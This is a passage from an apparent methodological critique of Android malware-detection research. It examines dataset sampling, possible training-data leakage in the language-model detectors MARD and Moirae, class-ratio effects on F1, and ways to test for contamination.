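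Chow and colleagues reviewed 42 datasets that they found in 527 papers on Android malware detection. They judged the datasets against their own five recommendations, which cover dates, test periods, markets, detection thresholds and size. Forty of the 42 violated at least three recommendations. Thirty-three were sampled without regard to the type of date, and more than half mixed apps from different sources. Seventeen were large enough by the reviewers' formula, but none came with a reason for its size.

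The reviewers proposed these standards in the same paper, so most of the datasets' creators could not have known about them. The two datasets that did better, from *TESSERACT* and Transcendent, share authors with the review. Some of the criteria are also debatable. The reviewers accepted only a threshold of exactly two engines, although other researchers prefer four or five. The date criterion was more lenient, since creators met it by stating which kind of date they had used. The survey is good evidence that researchers rarely explain how they sampled their apps, but it doesn't show that 40 datasets produced misleading scores.

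### An audit of *MARD*

Some recent detectors use language models, which can analyse code without any training on labelled malware. *MARD* (Zeng, Xian and colleagues, 2026) describes one for Android. A language model reads an app's manifest and picks out suspicious API calls. It then directs conventional analysis tools to trace what triggers each call and where the data go. A second model classifies the app based on this evidence.

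Zeng and colleagues report that MARD's F1 stayed above 0.84 in every year from 2017 to 2021, while the F1 of the method behind HCC, which they call CL-Malware, fell from about 0.90 to 0.71. They conclude that MARD resists concept drift.

*MARD* uses Gemini-3-Pro for the verdict and Qwen3-Coder-30B for the earlier steps. It doesn't report either model's training cutoff, the date at which the training data end. *Trident*, which also uses Gemini 3, gives that model's cutoff as January 2025, three years after the newest test apps. *MARD* therefore fails the first question in the table. Gemini may have been trained on text written after every app in the test, while the rival classifiers had to classify newer apps after training on older ones. A flat curve from 2017 to 2021 could result from immunity to drift or from training on text about all five years.

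Information about the test apps could have leaked into the model's training data. Two of the three test datasets are public, and security companies publish reports that name malicious apps, their servers and their methods. The model might have memorized the labels of particular apps, which would make the test nearly worthless. It might instead have learned how a malware family behaves. That knowledge is legitimate for finding old malware today, but nobody has it when a new family appears. Zeng and colleagues don't discuss either possibility.

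One of their experiments is evidence against the simplest kind of leak, in which the model recognises apps from their manifests. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, skipping the code-tracing step raised the number of errors on one dataset from 11 to 20. Tracing the code should have added little if the model had already recognised the apps. The experiment doesn't rule out leakage, because the traced code could still contain revealing details such as server names.

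**Size and class ratio.** The AndroZoo sample has 6,968 malicious and 7,122 benign apps. For the other two datasets, the published percentages match these counts:

| Dataset | Malicious apps | Caught | Benign apps | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICMalDroid 2020 | 51 | 50 | 73 | 6 |
| CIC-AndMal2017 | 80 | 72 | 78 | 6 |

The first row gives the F1 of 0.935 from the paper's abstract. Zeng and colleagues list 7,825 apps for that dataset, but the accuracies of all seven language models they tried on it correspond to whole numbers of apps out of 124. *MARD* made seven errors there. CL-Malware made nine in one comparison and five in another, where it had been trained on AndroZoo apps from 2011 to 2016. Chance could easily explain differences of two apps. On CIC-AndMal2017, *MARD* made 14 errors and CL-Malware made 35, a difference much too large for chance to explain easily.

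*MARD* flagged about 8% of benign apps in both datasets. For the AndroZoo test, the formula above gives roughly 42% malware and a false positive rate of 9%. The published F1 on that test is 0.87. With the same recall and false positive rate, it would be about 0.65 if 10% of apps were malware and 0.16 if 1% were. CL-Malware's published figures also convert to an F1 of about 0.65 at 10% malware, so *MARD* has no clear advantage over CL-Malware on the AndroZoo test as a whole.

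*MARD* counted an app as malware only if more than ten antivirus engines flagged it, and as goodware only if none did. A threshold this high probably inflates recall for every method. It may also have drawn the malware and goodware from different markets. Arp and colleagues found that about 80% of all AndroZoo apps came from Google Play, but that an app flagged by at least ten engines had a 70% chance of coming from a Chinese market. If the *MARD* sample has the same pattern, an app's origin is a clue to its label. The rival classifiers could have learned that clue in training but *MARD* could not, so the difference in origin may have favoured the rivals.

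The study shows that a language model with code-analysis tools can recognise most of the widely detected malware from 2017 to 2021 without training on labelled apps, for less than ten US cents an app. It does not show whether the system would do as well on malware that appeared after its models' training data ended.

### The same questions for *Moirae*

The same group's next detector, described in *Moirae* (Zeng, Xian and colleagues, 2026), runs each app in an emulator for two minutes. Language models then examine the screenshots, interface changes and API calls. MiniMax-M3 collects the evidence and GLM-5.1 gives the verdict. *Moirae* states no training cutoff for either model, but both are recent, so their training data almost certainly extend past 2021. Accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92% from 2017 to 2021, while recall fell to about 77% in 2021.

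The results for those five years together raise a different problem:

| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Published F1 | Implied share of malware | Implied false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Moirae* | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 25% | 9% |
| CL-Malware | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 50% | 16% |

The two detectors can't have been tested on the same mix of apps. *Moirae* has the higher accuracy partly because its test had a larger share of goodware, which it usually classifies correctly. That larger share also makes its F1 misleadingly low. If both tests had been half malware, *Moirae* would have led on both measures by about two points. If both had been 10% malware, its F1 would have been 0.64 and the other detector's 0.52. This adjustment corrects for the class ratio but not for other differences between the apps.

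The rival methods' scores also differ widely between the two papers. In both, the group trained MaMaDroid on AndroZoo apps from 2011 to 2016 and tested it on CICMalDroid 2020, but its F1 was 0.07 in *MARD* and 0.86 in *Moirae*. The *MARD* figure is for MaMaDroid's package version, and *Moirae* doesn't specify a version. DroidEvolver's F1 on apps from 2021 was 0.14 in *MARD* and 0.60 in *Moirae*. These gaps are larger than either new detector's lead over its best rival, so neither paper reliably measures how fast the older methods decay.

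### Testing whether a language model has seen the answers

Possible leakage is common in security research with language models. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 72 such papers from 2023 and 2024. The reviewers judged that leakage was present in 15, partly present in five and likely in another 27. A paper could be rated "likely" just because its test data were online before the model's training cutoff. *MARD* would probably get this rating, and so would *Moirae* if its models' cutoffs are as recent as they seem.

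Evertz and colleagues tested how much leakage could matter by adding test data to the training set of a model that detects vulnerable code. Adding 20% of the test set raised F1 by 0.08 to 0.11. This leak is much more direct than test data appearing on one web page among billions, because the model trained ten times on the leaked examples and their labels.

Evertz and colleagues then looked for real leakage and found none. They gave seven language models the first half of each of 100 commit messages (developers' notes on code changes) and 100 functions from a public vulnerability dataset. No model completed any of them, even approximately. They call this strong evidence that leakage is unlikely here. But a model can have learned that a certain app is a banking trojan without being able to reproduce its code, so the same check on *MARD* would test for only one form of leakage.

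A better check is to test on files from after the model's cutoff. *Trident*, in which Gemini 3 writes rules for detecting Windows malware, does this. Its main dataset was several years older than the model's cutoff, so the researchers also collected malicious programs first seen in 2026, using 4,307 to generate new rules and 589 to test them. Performance was comparable to that on the older dataset, and they concluded that leakage did not explain their method's success.

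The *Trident* test is the closest available evidence on *MARD*, whose verdicts come from the same family of models. But it measured only recall, and the model received thousands of examples from 2026 before the test. It is therefore weak evidence about a system like *MARD*, which gets no recent examples and has to rely on what its models learned in training.

*LAMD* (2025) uses a design closer to what *MARD* needs. It tests an Android detector built on GPT-4o-mini, using apps from after that model's training cutoff. It compares the detector with conventional classifiers trained on data from a matching period, so that none of the models could have learned from data from the test period.

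Testers can also compare scores before and after the training cutoff, as Evertz and colleagues recommend. (They write that a large drop afterwards may indicate the absence of leakage, but this must be a slip, since leakage would raise the earlier score.) With malware, a drop may come from leakage or from changes in the malware itself. Comparing two versions of a model with different cutoffs would help to separate these causes. Suppose one version's training data end in January 2024 and the other's in January 2025, and both classify the same apps from 2023 and 2024. If the newer version's lead is much larger on the 2024 apps than on the 2023 apps, it has probably benefited from what people wrote about the 2024 apps.
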